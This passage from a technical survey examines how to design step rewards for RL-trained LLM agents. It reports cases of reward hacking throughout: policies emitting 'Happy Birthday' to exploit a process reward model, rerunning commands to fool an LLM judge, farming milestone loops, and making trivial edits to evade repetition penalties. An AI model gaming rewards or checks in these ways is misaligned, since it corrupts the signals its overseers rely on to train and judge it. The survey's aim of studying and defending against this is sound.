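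Applying Clip first removes this bonus, because every score is then zero or less. That may be why the combination did best, although the differences are small enough to be chance. Clip brings a different risk, since an agent can avoid all the penalties by doing nothing. With η = 0.8, the direct route to the pillows incurs penalties of 0.6 on the search page and 0.3 on the product page, or 0.9 in total. If a correct order is worth 1, an agent that succeeds less than 90% of the time gets a higher average score by never starting. Giving the order a weight of 5, as in these experiments, lowers that threshold to 18%. Clip is better suited to a PRM that judges correctness and gives most good steps a score near 1 than to one that measures progress.

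### Paying only for the worst step

People who use a PRM to choose among finished solutions often judge each solution by its lowest step score, on the principle that one wrong line ruins a proof. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, brought this rule into training. If w is the worst step of a solution, then

- a step up to and including w has a return equal to the score of w
- a step after w has a return of 0.

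In practice, the trainer uses a smooth version of the minimum. It multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), with the weights adding up to 1, and sums the results as usual. With T = 0.1, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest scores.

In one of the paper's examples, the policy wrote three steps of preliminary thinking, which the PRM scored highly, and then six steps of calculation, some of them wrong. Summing the step scores gave the thinking steps positive returns (2.54 for the first) and all six calculation steps negative ones, which trains the policy to think about the problem without solving it. The minimum rule gave all nine steps negative returns, with the largest penalty on the first wrong step.

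With summed scores, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, its average over five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% to about 30%. With the minimum rule, the same PRM and no verified answers, its best checkpoint averaged 49.3%, against 48.3% for training on verified answers alone. It also needed only about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. Adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%, but nearly all of that gain came from one contest, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average on the other four benchmarks rose by only 0.6 points.

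The minimum rule delayed exploitation but didn't prevent it. The PRM-only run broke down at about update 270, with process rewards rising as verified accuracy fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on the PRM alone. The policy had begun to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM reads a response from left to right, so it rated these openings highly without any information about whether a solution followed. Under the minimum rule, a response scores well if it has no bad steps, and a very short response has few steps that could be bad.

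The choice of baseline also created an exploit. The trainer subtracted the other responses' average step score at every step, so responses with more steps had it subtracted more times, and the policy learned to put its whole solution into one very long step. Computing the baseline per token fixed the problem.

Cheng and colleagues tested the rule of taking the lowest step score only on mathematics. One difficulty in applying it to agents is that, when scores measure progress, the lowest is almost always the first. The minimum of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 is 0.2, and it stays 0.2 whether the agent buys the pillows, loops or gives up after the search. The rule therefore gives no extra reward for looping, but it also gives none for further progress.

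Scores for correctness avoid that difficulty but not the other: agents routinely make a mistake and repair it. Suppose a good step scores +0.4 and opening the page for the wrong pillows scores −0.6. One agent opens the wrong page, goes back, finds the right pillows and orders them. Another opens the wrong page, puts the wrong pillows in the basket (−0.4) and orders them (−0.5).

| | Sum of scores | Minimum | Smooth version, T = 0.1 |
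|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the mistake and repairs it | +1.4 | −0.6 | −0.60 |
| Makes the mistake and buys the wrong pillows | −1.1 | −0.6 | −0.56 |

The minimum rule gives these agents the same score, and the smooth version scores the one that buys the wrong pillows slightly higher, because its later, milder errors dilute the worst one. Every step of the repair gets a return of zero or very close to zero, while the sensible search before the mistake gets the full penalty. A verified outcome reward would rank the two agents correctly, so the minimum rule can still be useful here, but it doesn't help an agent learn to recover. Rewarding signed changes in potential does help, because going back from the wrong page raises the potential and earns an immediate reward.

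### Advantages add up correctly and Q-values do not

Signed changes in any potential can be used as step rewards, but some potentials help the agent learn more than others. A natural choice is the agent's chance of eventual success, which trainers estimate from repeated rollouts. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that the method of turning these estimates into step rewards matters greatly.

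Their result compares two quantities, both of which depend on a reference policy, μ, that finishes the task after the step in question. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the average later reward if the agent takes action a in state s and μ then takes over. The value, V(s), is the average if μ acts from s onwards. The advantage is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If the trainer uses A, the advantage under policy μ, as the step reward, the expected total for any policy π is J(π) − J(μ), where J is the true average reward. J(μ) doesn't depend on π, so the policy with the highest expected total is also the best at the task, even if μ is a poor policy.

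No such result holds for Q. In Jia and colleagues' counterexample, the agent chooses between page b and page c, then picks an option on that page. The options on page b give rewards of 1 and 0, and those on page c give 2/3 and 1/2. The reference policy goes to b and would pick the worse option on either page.

| Route, with the better option at the end | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
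|---|---|---|---|
| Page b | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Page c | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

An agent trained on summed Q-values chooses page c and loses a third of the available reward. The sum counts the expected reward from page c twice, once when the agent arrives and again when it picks an option. The advantage avoids this double counting by subtracting the reward the agent already expected on arrival.

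The same cancellation occurs with advantages. When the only true reward comes at the end, the advantage of any earlier step is the average value of the next state minus the value of the present one, which is a signed change with V as the potential. The labels trainers get by averaging the later rewards of rollouts are Q-values, so adding them up step by step is the mistake in the counterexample, and it makes the loop in the shop worth 1.3.

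The theorem allows for errors in a learned advantage, but the possible loss grows with the number of steps and with how far a new policy can stray from the states on which the model learned. When a model predicts advantages directly, nothing makes them sum to zero around a loop. If it gives +0.32 for putting the pillows in the basket and −0.28 for taking them out, the agent gains 0.04 each time it repeats the loop. An LLM judge that rates how much progress each step made has the same weakness. A trainer can avoid it by having the model score states and rewarding each step by the change in score, because any error in the score for the pillows being in the basket is then added once and subtracted once, and cancels over the loop.

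## Do repetition penalties and one-time milestone credit stop an agent from farming steps?

Scoring states instead of steps makes a basket loop worthless, but many trainers only have a judge that scores steps, or want to reward particular events such as a useful search. They can protect these rewards from farming by recording what the agent has already done. With a repetition penalty, the agent loses reward when it repeats an action. With one-time milestone credit, it earns a reward only the first time it reaches an intermediate state, such as having the pillows in the basket.

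A repetition penalty takes three operations after each step:

1. Reduce the step to a signature, for example the tool call without differences in spacing.
2. Compare the signature with those on record for this rollout, and subtract a penalty if it matches one.
3. Add the signature to the record.

For one-time milestone credit, the trainer starts with a list of milestones and an empty record. After each step, a program checks whether the agent has reached a listed milestone that isn't in the record yet. If it has, the program rewards the agent and records the milestone.

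Repetition is difficult to detect because the state includes the agent's whole history, so the agent is never in the same state twice. Any test for repetition has to ignore some of that history, and what it ignores determines which behaviour the trainer punishes.

### Tests for repetition

*DeLoop* (2026) counts a step as a repeat only if an earlier step made the same tool call with the same arguments and got the same result. A repeated call that returns something new doesn't count. In the paper's example, an agent counts clusters of online servers on a grid and should mark each server it visits. It runs the same search three times without marking the server it found, so the second and third searches return the same coordinates and count as repeats.

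To detect repeated web pages, a trainer can compare hashes, which are short codes computed from each page's content. But changing a single character, such as the last digit of a clock, changes the hash, so this method misses many real repeats. Comparing page addresses can mistake new content for a repeat, because a shop can show different content at the same address.

Exact tests also miss rewording. *DeepDive* (2025) penalises a search agent according to the average similarity between its queries in a rollout, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. *MARS* (Qi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses Jaccard similarity, the number of elements two commands share divided by the number of distinct elements across both. If the elements are words, "28 inch washable pillow" and "28 inch washable double-sided pillow" share four of five distinct words, a similarity of 0.8.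 A threshold of 0.75 would treat the second query as a repeat, even though only the second specifies the right product.

Comparing search results as well as queries reduces such mistakes. *ModalSearcher* (2026) counts two searches as repeats only if their queries have a cosine similarity above 0.9 and at least three of their five results overlap. It uses this test to monitor training. Over 110 updates, repeated searches became less common overall while answer accuracy rose. *SimRec* (2026), which trains a recommendation agent, counts a search as non-redundant only if the query is new and the results contain at least one new item.

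Some algorithms need to detect sameness for purposes other than penalizing repetition. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) describes GiGPO, which uses textual similarity to find steps that different rollouts took from the same state, then compares how well they turned out. A false match makes the algorithm compare actions taken in different states.

### What the penalties achieve in search agents

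*StepSearch* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) penalizes each search by the share of its documents that earlier searches in the rollout had already returned. If two out of three were already found, the penalty is 0.67, however much the agent rewords its query.

The step reward is an information gain minus this penalty. The gain depends on knowing in advance which documents contain the facts needed for the answer. For each of these, the trainer records the closest match that the agent has found so far, on a scale from 0 to 1:

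gain = average over needed documents of max(new match − best match so far, 0)

This is a graded form of one-time credit. The rewards for a document add up to its best match score, so the total gain over a rollout can't exceed 1, however many searches the agent runs.

The next table averages exact-match accuracy over four sets of questions that require several facts. Unlike the 3-billion-parameter runs, the 7-billion-parameter runs also included a reward for good search keywords, so scores are best compared within each column.

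| Step reward | 7B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4% | 18.0% |
| Penalty only | 34.0% | 19.0% |
| Gain only | 31.5% | 29.8% |
| Gain minus penalty | 36.2% | 30.0% |

The penalty alone helped little in either model. Adding it to the gain reward improved the larger model by 4.7 points and the smaller one by almost nothing. Wang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that a penalty makes an agent search with less repetition when another reward signals what is worth finding, but does not teach it to search well.

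The penalty can also outweigh the reward for a useful discovery. Suppose a question needs two documents, and a refined query improves the match for one of them from 0.2 to 0.9. Averaged over the two documents, the gain is 0.35. If two of the three documents the query returns had already been retrieved, the penalty is 0.67, and the search that found the missing fact receives a net reward of −0.32.

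Qi and colleagues give a bonus for avoiding repetition instead of a penalty for repeating. Their agents use shell commands to search text collections in several languages. If the final answer is correct, the agent gets a bonus proportional to the share of its commands that are distinct, with near-duplicates counted as one. The bonus cut repeated searches from 22.33% to 4.89% and the average number of commands from 5.51 to 2.56. Accuracy on the main test rose only from 39.79% to 40.64%, so most of the repetition had wasted computation without preventing correct answers.

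An agent can also exploit a ratio of distinct searches to total searches. Running one search twice gives a ratio of 0.5, but adding eight different, useless searches raises it to 0.9. A separate penalty on rollout length reduces the incentive to do this.

*SAAS* (2026) counts searches instead of comparing them. For questions that require searching, it takes the fewest searches used by any correct rollout in the group and penalises the other correct rollouts for each search beyond that number. If one correct rollout uses two searches and another uses five, it penalises the second for three. A lucky guess could set the minimum, and the agent would then be penalised for checking its answer.

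### A guard that can only punish

*StepSearch* and *MARS* target waste, whereas Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, had to deal with repetition that misled a language-model judge. They train agents that repair software and work in a terminal. The agent first writes a plan, and the trainer then divides its rollout into stages, such as reproducing a fault or testing a repair. Programs check some of each stage's goals, and the language model judges the rest. One of the judged goals is that the agent repeatedly tries to fix and retest its work, but an agent can satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times without fixing anything.

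To prevent this, they added a score for each tool call, which is −1 if the call breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. Programs written in Python and Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, apply six rules, two of which concern printing. They penalise:

- the third run in a row of the same command
- running a command again within a stage when nothing has modified the environment
- commands that do nothing, including a pause of a fixed number of seconds
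- commands and scripts that only print fixed text
- any step before the last in which the agent takes no action.

The outcome counts as +1 or −1. A stage that meets its goals adds 0.5 in a successful rollout and 0.2 in a failed one, and a stage that misses them subtracts the same amount. A step that breaks a rule gets −1 or its ordinary reward, whichever is lower.

| Rollout and stage | Ordinary step | Step that breaks a rule |
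|---|---|---|
| Success, stage meets its goals | 1.5 | −1 |
| Success, stage misses them | 0.5 | −1 |
| Failure, stage meets its goals | −0.8 | −1 |
| Failure, stage misses them | −1.2 | −1.2 |

The trainer uses these values only when every rollout in a group fails or at least 75% succeed. In other groups, each step gets only the outcome reward, so there is no stage reward to exploit and no penalty.

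By this formula, the guard is much weaker in failed rollouts. If every rollout in a group fails and most stages miss their goals, the average reward is close to −1.2. An agent that deceives the judge with reruns gets −0.8 for its ordinary steps and −1 for the reruns. Both are above average, so the update makes the reruns slightly more likely.

The guard worked well in practice. Wang, Friedland and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 30 updates with and without it. The model started at 44.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs, and reached 56.0% with the guard and 49.4% without it. Without the guard, repeated commands rose by 66.8% compared with the starting model, and the agent made 18.7% more tool calls than the guarded one. The unguarded agent also filled its context with printed text and placeholder commands. The guarded agent showed almost none of this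 behaviour.

The unguarded agent still improved on its starting point, so exploitation wasted only part of the training. The experiment removed all six rules together, so it doesn't show how much the two rules on repetition contributed. The count of repeated commands also relied on the guard's own rules, so it would miss any trick those rules don't detect.

In a check of 1,200 training rollouts, the judge's stage verdicts were wrong only 4.84% of the time. But a low average error rate does little to prevent exploitation when the policy can learn to produce the cases the judge gets wrong.

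### What punishment may teach instead

A step score of −1 or 0 is hard to farm because extra steps never earn a positive score. Clip, the rule that removes every positive step score, is hard to farm for the same reason.

The protection can disappear if the trainer adds a reward for stopping the bad behaviour. *PokeRL* (2026), which trains an agent to play the video game *Pokémon Red*, looks for repetitive patterns in the last 20 actions. It penalises them and gives a small bonus when the agent breaks out of one. If the bonus exceeds the penalties received before breaking out, the agent gains reward each time it enters and leaves a pattern.

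Normalisation can have a similar effect. If other steps in the group were punished, subtracting the group average gives a harmless step that scored 0 a positive advantage. *Lean4AgenticRL* averages over the steps within each stage, so extra steps don't give the stage more weight in the update.

Like Clip, the guard may teach an agent to stop early if the agent rarely completes a task. The rule against steps without an action doesn't prevent this, because it exempts the last step.

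An agent may also learn to avoid repetition penalties by making trivial changes. It can add a comment to a command, alternate between two commands or change an irrelevant option. Under the rules above, it could also make a meaningless edit to a file before each test, so that the environment has changed and the next run doesn't count as a repeat. A looser similarity test would catch some of these tricks, but it would also penalize legitimate refinements more often, like the second pillow query.

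### What happens when a milestone is undone

One-time credit instead limits farming by capping the total reward from milestones. If there are four milestones worth 0.3 each, the agent can earn at most 1.2 from them in a rollout of any length. The cap holds only if the trainer gives no further credit when the agent loses a milestone and reaches it again. For example, if having the pillows in the basket is worth 0.3, the agent must not earn another 0.3 by taking them out and putting them back.

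| When the agent removes the pillows | Fill | Remove | Refill | Profit from each further loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps the payment and the record stays | +0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It repays the reward and the record clears | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |
| It keeps the payment and the record clears | +0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0.3 |

The third rule makes farming possible again. A programmer who checks only whether the pillows were in the basket one step earlier can easily implement this rule by mistake. The second rule gives the same rewards as potential-based shaping, but the agent also loses 0.3 if the shop removes the pillows because they have sold out. The first rule avoids that penalty but lets an agent keep the reward after emptying its basket for no reason.

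The record of completed milestones must also be specific enough to credit repeated steps that the task requires. If the customer wants two sets of pillows, a one-time milestone called "pillows in basket" gives no credit for the second set. Recording the required quantity lets the agent earn credit for the second set but not for a third.

### Milestones in phone and web agents

*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) applies one-time milestone credit to agents that operate phone apps. A language model reads a successful rollout and lists its milestones in order. A pointer marks the next unrewarded one. At each step, a small language model measures how closely a description of the agent's action resembles that milestone. If the similarity exceeds 0.75, the agent earns a reward and the pointer moves to the next milestone. The pointer never moves back, so the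 agent can't earn a reward for the same milestone twice.

The matching was right for 81.3% of 500 human-labelled pairs. GPT-4o was right for about 85%, but took 780 seconds, compared with 11 for the matching. Because the matching compares descriptions of actions, it can reward a click on "add to basket" even if the click fails and the basket stays empty.

The order of the list can also cause trouble, since an agent that finds a shortcut that skips the second milestone can't get credit for the third. In a task that involved deleting a note, agents trained with a fixed list often reached the first two milestones but seldom the later ones, because their route had changed. Zheng and colleagues therefore let the language model revise the list when a better successful rollout appears. Across two test sets, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 52.6% success with revised lists, against 52.2% with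 fixed lists written by people. The advantage was larger for a 3-billion-parameter model, at 44.3% against 42.0%.

| Reward in training | AndroidWorld, 7B model | WebShop, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 39.7% | 50.0% |
| Step scores from an LLM judge | 36.2% | 51.7% |
| Adaptive milestones | 44.0% | 57.0% |

The lead over outcome rewards on AndroidWorld amounts to five of 116 tasks. A lead also appeared on WebShop and in a household text game, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

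Besides one-time milestone credit, these agents receive a reward for every step of a failed rollout. This reward is k/K, where K is the number of milestones on the list and k is the number the agent reached. An agent that reaches three out of four and then wanders until it runs out of turns gets 0.75, before weighting, for each wandering step. The algorithm doesn't add these rewards into a growing total, but it still makes the wandering more likely if the other failed attempts did worse. This reward is the part of the design least protected against useless steps, yet removing it reduced performance more than any other change tested.

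*ProgRM* (2025) instead trains a model to estimate how much of a task is complete and rewards the agent for the change in that estimate from one step to the next. A program labels the training data by finding the longest sequence of actions that similar successful rollouts share and treating those actions as key steps. If the sequence has five actions, reaching the third sets progress to 0.6, where it stays until the next key step, so a useless scroll in between earns no reward.

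On 150 test tasks in the WikiHow app, an agent trained with this reward succeeded 59.33% of the time, one task more than an agent trained with a learned outcome reward. Using milestones from the test environment instead of the automatic labels raised success to 62.00%. Failures from useless repetition fell more than failures to find the right article, the other common kind. Rewarding progress over the last three steps instead of only the last one reduced success from 62.00% to 54.00%. The longer window also credits the two steps after a real advance, even if they achieve nothing.

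Web agents often repeat steps. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck midway in nearly half its attempts at WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks on simulated websites. Their training method, which adds milestone rewards, raised a 12-billion-parameter model's success rate from 6.4% to 43.0%. That increase reflects the whole method, not just the milestone rewards, so the 38.4% reached by the best earlier open model is a fairer comparison. They present milestones as more reliable than a PRM's scores, but Gemini 2.5 Pro decides whether the agent has reached one. The agent can therefore still be rewarded for a milestone it never reached, even if each milestone is credited only once.

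A milestone is harder to fake if the checker sees only its effect. *DynaRev* (2026), a test of how web agents handle changing instructions, uses a checker that sees the current page but not the agent's reasoning, past actions or final answer. Each milestone is a stage of the task that agents can reach by different routes through the site. Reaching the search stage counts even if there are no matching products. This works for *DynaRev*, which uses milestones to time the next instruction, but an agent trained on these milestones would be rewarded for searches that find nothing.

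### Four cases that look like farming

Useful work on the web often involves repetition. The table shows how three simple tests treat four common situations.

| Situation | Same call as before | Same call and same result | Same address as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refreshing a slow page | Penalty | Penalty until the page changes | Penalty |
| Reopening a product to compare it | Penalty | Penalty if the page is unchanged | Penalty |
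| Retrying after a network error | Penalty | No penalty if the retry works | Penalty |
| Reading new content at an old address | Penalty if the call is the same | No penalty | Penalty |

One-time milestones cause less trouble here, because repeating a step earns nothing but also costs nothing.

Slow pages are difficult even for the strict test in *DeLoop*. If an order page displays "processing" three times, the agent gets no new information, but waiting may still be right. *OpenWebRL* (2026) gives its browser agent a separate action that waits for a chosen number of seconds, so it need not keep refreshing. *Lean4AgenticRL* would penalise the equivalent terminal command, which blocks an easy way to add steps but would be a poor rule for websites. A limited allowance is safer, such as the one in *SimRec*, which permits a number of free turns before penalising long interactions and caps the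 penalty.

An agent shopping for a pillow may reopen the first product page after seeing a second so that it can compare them. A repetition penalty that starts only after several visits allows this. *PokeRL* starts penalising a location after three visits and increases the penalty after five. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) uses a visual judge to separate unproductive loops from purposeful exploration when selecting training examples. This is safer than having the judge score the agent during training, because the agent could then learn to make a loop look purposeful.

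Network errors are simpler, because the browser or tool usually reports them. A trainer can leave failed calls out of the record, so that the retry counts as a first attempt, and limit the number of unpenalized retries. Rewarding retries is riskier. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists ReZero, a search agent that earns a bonus for each retry, with smaller bonuses for later retries. The survey's formula requires only a valid format for the bonus, so the agent could collect it by retrying searches that had already worked.

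A page can change while its address stays the same, which shows why the visible page is a poor substitute for the state of the task. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that the full state includes databases, files and application memory that the agent can't see, and that delays and background updates can change what follows an action. Two identical screens may therefore correspond to different states. In a simulated shop, the trainer can read the basket, selected size and order status directly from the database and compare those instead.

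Some matches between steps or between achievements will remain uncertain. In those cases, a repetition penalty should treat the two steps as different, because missing a repeat only lets the agent escape one penalty, while flagging a new step as a repeat penalizes useful work. Milestone credit should treat the two achievements as the same, because counting an old achievement as new rewards the agent again, and a policy can learn to cause that error.

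## Should step rewards count only when the task is verified as done?

Crediting each milestone only once limits the reward an agent can collect from useless steps, but an agent that never places an order still keeps what it collected. A trainer can remove this reward from failed rollouts by gating the step rewards, which means counting them only if the verifier accepts the whole rollout. Some trainers gate differently, using step scores only when the verifier gives every rollout in a group the same verdict, so that the agent has something to learn from when it always fails.

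### Adding and multiplying the same scores

Suppose the shopping agent attempts the pillow order four times. Rollouts A and B succeed, while C and D fail. C browses many suitable products without buying any, so its step scores add up to 2.0, the highest total of the four. The table shows the GRPO advantages when the trainer adds the outcome to the step scores and when it multiplies the step scores by the outcome.

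| Rollout | Outcome | Summed step scores | Sum | Advantage | Product | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | +0.04 | 0.4 | +0.30 |
| B | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | +0.65 | 0.8 | +1.51 |
| C | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | +0.95 | 0 | −0.90 |
| D | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −1.64 | 0 | −0.90 |

If step rewards are added to the outcome reward, a rollout that bought nothing gets the highest advantage, so the update makes its browsing more likely. Multiplying them instead gives both failed rollouts 0, which is below average.

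Multiplication has a fault of its own. If A's step scores add up to 0.1 instead of 0.4, its advantage drops to −0.37, and the update discourages a rollout that completed the order. A trainer can avoid this by paying for success itself and treating the step scores as a bonus:

reward = outcome × (1 + λ × process)

Here λ is the weight of the bonus. The next table uses λ = 0.5.

| Rollout | Advantage with outcome × process | Advantage with the bonus |
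|---|---|---|
| A (step scores now 0.1) | −0.37 | +0.70 |
| B | +1.72 | +1.26 |
| C and D | −0.67 | −0.98 |

The bonus has to be small when most rollouts succeed. Suppose k out of G rollouts succeed and P is the highest possible process score. The worst case for a successful rollout is to score 0 while the other successes all score P. It still beats the group's average if

λP < (G − k) / (k − 1)

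With two successes in four, the limit is 2. With seven in eight, it is only 1/6.

When every rollout in a group succeeds, λ has no effect. Each reward is 1 + λ × process, and GRPO removes the 1 by subtracting the mean and removes λ by dividing by the standard deviation. The advantages are the same as if the trainer had used the process scores alone. An agent that has nearly mastered a task would therefore learn mostly from the scorer, even if λ were tiny. Skipping these groups avoids the problem, and omitting the division at least lets λ limit the scorer's influence.

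Whether −0.37 is fair for A depends on why its step scores were low. A low reward is reasonable if the agent found the right pillows by luck. But if the scorer wrongly gave low scores to a sensible rollout, the trainer has punished a success. Multiplication makes sense if the trainer trusts the scorer to detect luck. A trainer who trusts the verifier more would do better with the bonus.

### Multiplying success by quality

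*HaPRL* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to answer questions about large images by zooming in on parts of them, and multiplies a score for the agent's search by 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For 1,104 training questions, people first searched the images themselves, and the researchers condensed their mouse movements into a short account of where they looked and what they found. During training, one model checks the agent's answer. If the answer is right, another model compares the agent's search with the human one and rates five qualities, such as whether the views support the answer. The reward is the weighted average of these ratings, from 0 to 1. If the answer is wrong, the reward is 0 and the search isn't judged. Because the score covers the whole rollout, extra steps don't automatically add to it.

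A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 44.3% across six test sets with this reward and 34.0% with outcome rewards alone. Chen and colleagues tested four models on each set, and their method won all 24 comparisons.

They also argue that outcome rewards made the searching worse. On the hardest set, outcome training raised accuracy from 6.6% to 8.5%, while the judge's average rating of the correct rollouts fell from 71.5 to 65.6. But there were only 7 correct answers out of 106 before outcome training and 9 after, so the fall in the average rating could easily be chance.

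Counting step rewards only when the task is verified as done doesn't make up for a bad scorer. When Chen and colleagues gave the judge a human search from the wrong question, average accuracy fell to 28.6%, below both training with outcome rewards and the 31.4% the model had reached before any reinforcement learning. Wrong answers still received no reward in that run, so accuracy fell because the judge ranked the correct rollouts badly. When the judge had no human search for comparison, its ratings raised accuracy to 36.4%, only 2.4 points above training with outcome rewards.

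Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimSearcher*, multiply three factors to train web-research agents that waste less effort. The first is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second depends on the number of tool calls:

factor = 2 / (1 + e^d), where d = (calls − fewest calls) / fewest calls

"Fewest calls" means the smallest number in any successful rollout of the group. That rollout gets a factor of 1, and a rollout with twice as many calls gets 0.54. The third factor applies the same formula to the length of the agent's text. Programs compute both efficiency factors from counts, so neither is a learned process reward, but they show what happens when a trainer multiplies several factors.

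A correct rollout with twice the calls and twice the text earns 0.54 × 0.54 = 0.29. If the only other success in a group of four earns 1, the group's average is 0.32, so the update discourages the first rollout even though it was correct. A lucky guess made without any tool call can do more harm, because the fewest calls is then 0 and only a tiny constant in the formula's denominator prevents division by zero. Every success that used a call then gets a factor of practically 0, as if it had failed.

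The agent still did well. It answered 69.9% of questions correctly on GAIA, a test for general assistants, with an average of 20.13 rounds of tool calls. Without the correctness factor, accuracy fell to 13.6% and the agent almost stopped using tools, averaging 0.07 rounds. This ablation shows how easily an agent exploits an efficiency reward when nothing in the reward depends on being right, but it doesn't compare multiplying the factors with adding them. When Xie and colleagues instead removed the two efficiency factors, accuracy fell on GAIA but rose slightly on the other three tests, where the agent used 43% to 59% more rounds.

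### Paying a bonus on top of success

*OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer test of the gate. It trains an agent to judge which of two long answers to a question is better, using evidence the agent looks up in an encyclopedia or in collections of scientific and medical papers. The agent receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, plus a bonus with a weight of 0.5 for choosing suitable search tools. It receives nothing for a wrong verdict, whichever tools it chose.

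Without the tool bonus, the agent searched too little and judged less accurately. When it received the bonus regardless of its verdict, it searched far too much in both training and testing. This second result is better evidence for gating than the *SlimSearcher* ablation, because correctness stayed in the reward and only the condition on the bonus changed. However, the evidence for over-searching is a training curve and a description, with no accuracy figure. Doubling the weight of the gated bonus made no significant difference.

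*Posterior-GRPO* (2025) applies the same condition to programming. A reward model scores the policy's reasoning, and that score counts only if the program passes its tests. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way did 4.5% better than one trained on test results alone.

Partly correct answers complicate the bonus. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, train an agent whose search engine may miss a page because the query uses the wrong version of a name, so they want to encourage persistence. A language model gives the answer a grade, y, of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If N is the number of tool calls, the reward before penalties is

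reward = 0.9y × (1 + min(0.005N, 0.15))

The bonus stops growing at 30 calls. Without that cap, an answer graded 0.75 would earn more than a fully correct answer without searches once the agent had made 67 calls. The agent averaged 55 calls in testing, so it could plausibly make that many. With the cap, a worse answer always earns less than a better one, no matter how much the agent searches. For example, an answer graded 0.75 earns at most 0.78, while a fully correct one earns at least 0.9.

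Nong and colleagues sample 16 rollouts per question and cap the bonus at 15%, so a fully correct rollout always scores above the group's average if at least two others earn nothing. If all 16 are fully correct, however, their rewards differ only by the number of calls, apart from penalties, and the agent learns to search more on questions it already answers correctly. The bonus also ignores whether a search was useful. The agent improved from 51.1% to 59.8% on one search test, but Nong and colleagues did not train a version without the gate, so how much the gate contributed to that gain is unknown.

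Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, turned to gating after adding reward terms together had failed. Verma's search agent had levelled off on outcome rewards, so the next version used the sum of five terms. Two were rewards, one for the overlap in words between the agent's answer and the correct one (F1) and one for answers that the retrieved text supported. The other three were penalties for tool calls, repeated queries and invalid actions. By update 1,000 the training reward had climbed to about 0.50, but average exact-match accuracy on separate test questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The run collapsed at update 1,302 as the agent's outputs hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and the run collapsed again at update 1,416.

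The replacement reward was

reward = F1 + g × (the other four terms), where g = F1 × sigmoid(F1)

The sigmoid is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. The gate, g, is 0 when the answer shares no words with the correct one, 0.17 when F1 is 0.3, and 0.73 when the answer is perfect. Verma reports that the gate stopped the exploitation.

A smooth gate gives a nearly correct answer some credit for good searching, while a gate of 0 or 1 would give it none. This is a better reason to use a smooth gate than one of Verma's, that it keeps the reward differentiable, because policy-gradient methods never differentiate the reward. The drawback is that wrong answers also get some credit if they happen to share words with the right one.

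Verma's gate also switches off the penalties when the answer is completely wrong. An agent that repeats a search forty times before giving such an answer is penalized no more than one that searches once. *LEXIHORIZON* applies its repeated-content penalty outside the gate, so the penalty still lowers the reward for failed rollouts. Gating only the rewards is safer, provided the penalties aren't so large that an agent that often fails gets a higher reward by giving up at once.

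### When every rollout fails

Gating brings back the problem that made trainers want step rewards, which is that the agent learns nothing from a group in which every rollout fails. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, all G rollouts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. For a group of eight, that is 43% when the agent succeeds 10% of the time and 85% when it succeeds 2% of the time.

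*VeriGate* reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt at 45.6% of the math problems in one training set and 82.9% of those in a harder one. One pass of outcome training reduced these shares only to 39.9% and 78.2%.

*VeriGate* therefore uses the PRM only in groups where every rollout fails. The trainer gives each step the sum of the PRM's scores from that step onwards, then normalises these sums across all steps in the group. If some rollouts succeed and others fail, it uses outcome rewards alone.

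The table gives average accuracy over the paper's six mathematics tests for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with two ways of using the PRM.

| How the PRM's scores enter the update | PRM scores alone, in every group | Outcome rewards, with the PRM when all fail |
|---|---|---|
| One reward per solution, the product of its step scores | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Separate credit for each step | 21.7% | 27.8% |

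Outcome rewards alone averaged 24.8% with ordinary GRPO and 26.6% with a corrected version called Dr. GRPO. Restricting the PRM to failed groups made even the crude product of step scores work, so this restriction mattered more than the method of assigning credit. The evidence that the PRM adds much to outcome rewards is weaker. *VeriGate* leads Dr. GRPO only because of one contest, AMC, and its average on the other five tests is slightly lower.

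The fallback also lets the agent exploit the PRM in groups that have no success to limit it. *VeriGate* includes a proof that the advantages don't change if all of a problem's summed scores are increased by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive factor. But the proof doesn't cover adding steps, which still increases the first step's sum if scores are positive. Rewarding signed changes in a state's score would be safer here.

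More signal also doesn't guarantee more verified success, which stayed close to zero on an especially hard subset of problems with every method, including *VeriGate*. *VeriGate*'s experiments cover only mathematics, but the stage rewards in *Lean4AgenticRL* have a similar switch for software agents.

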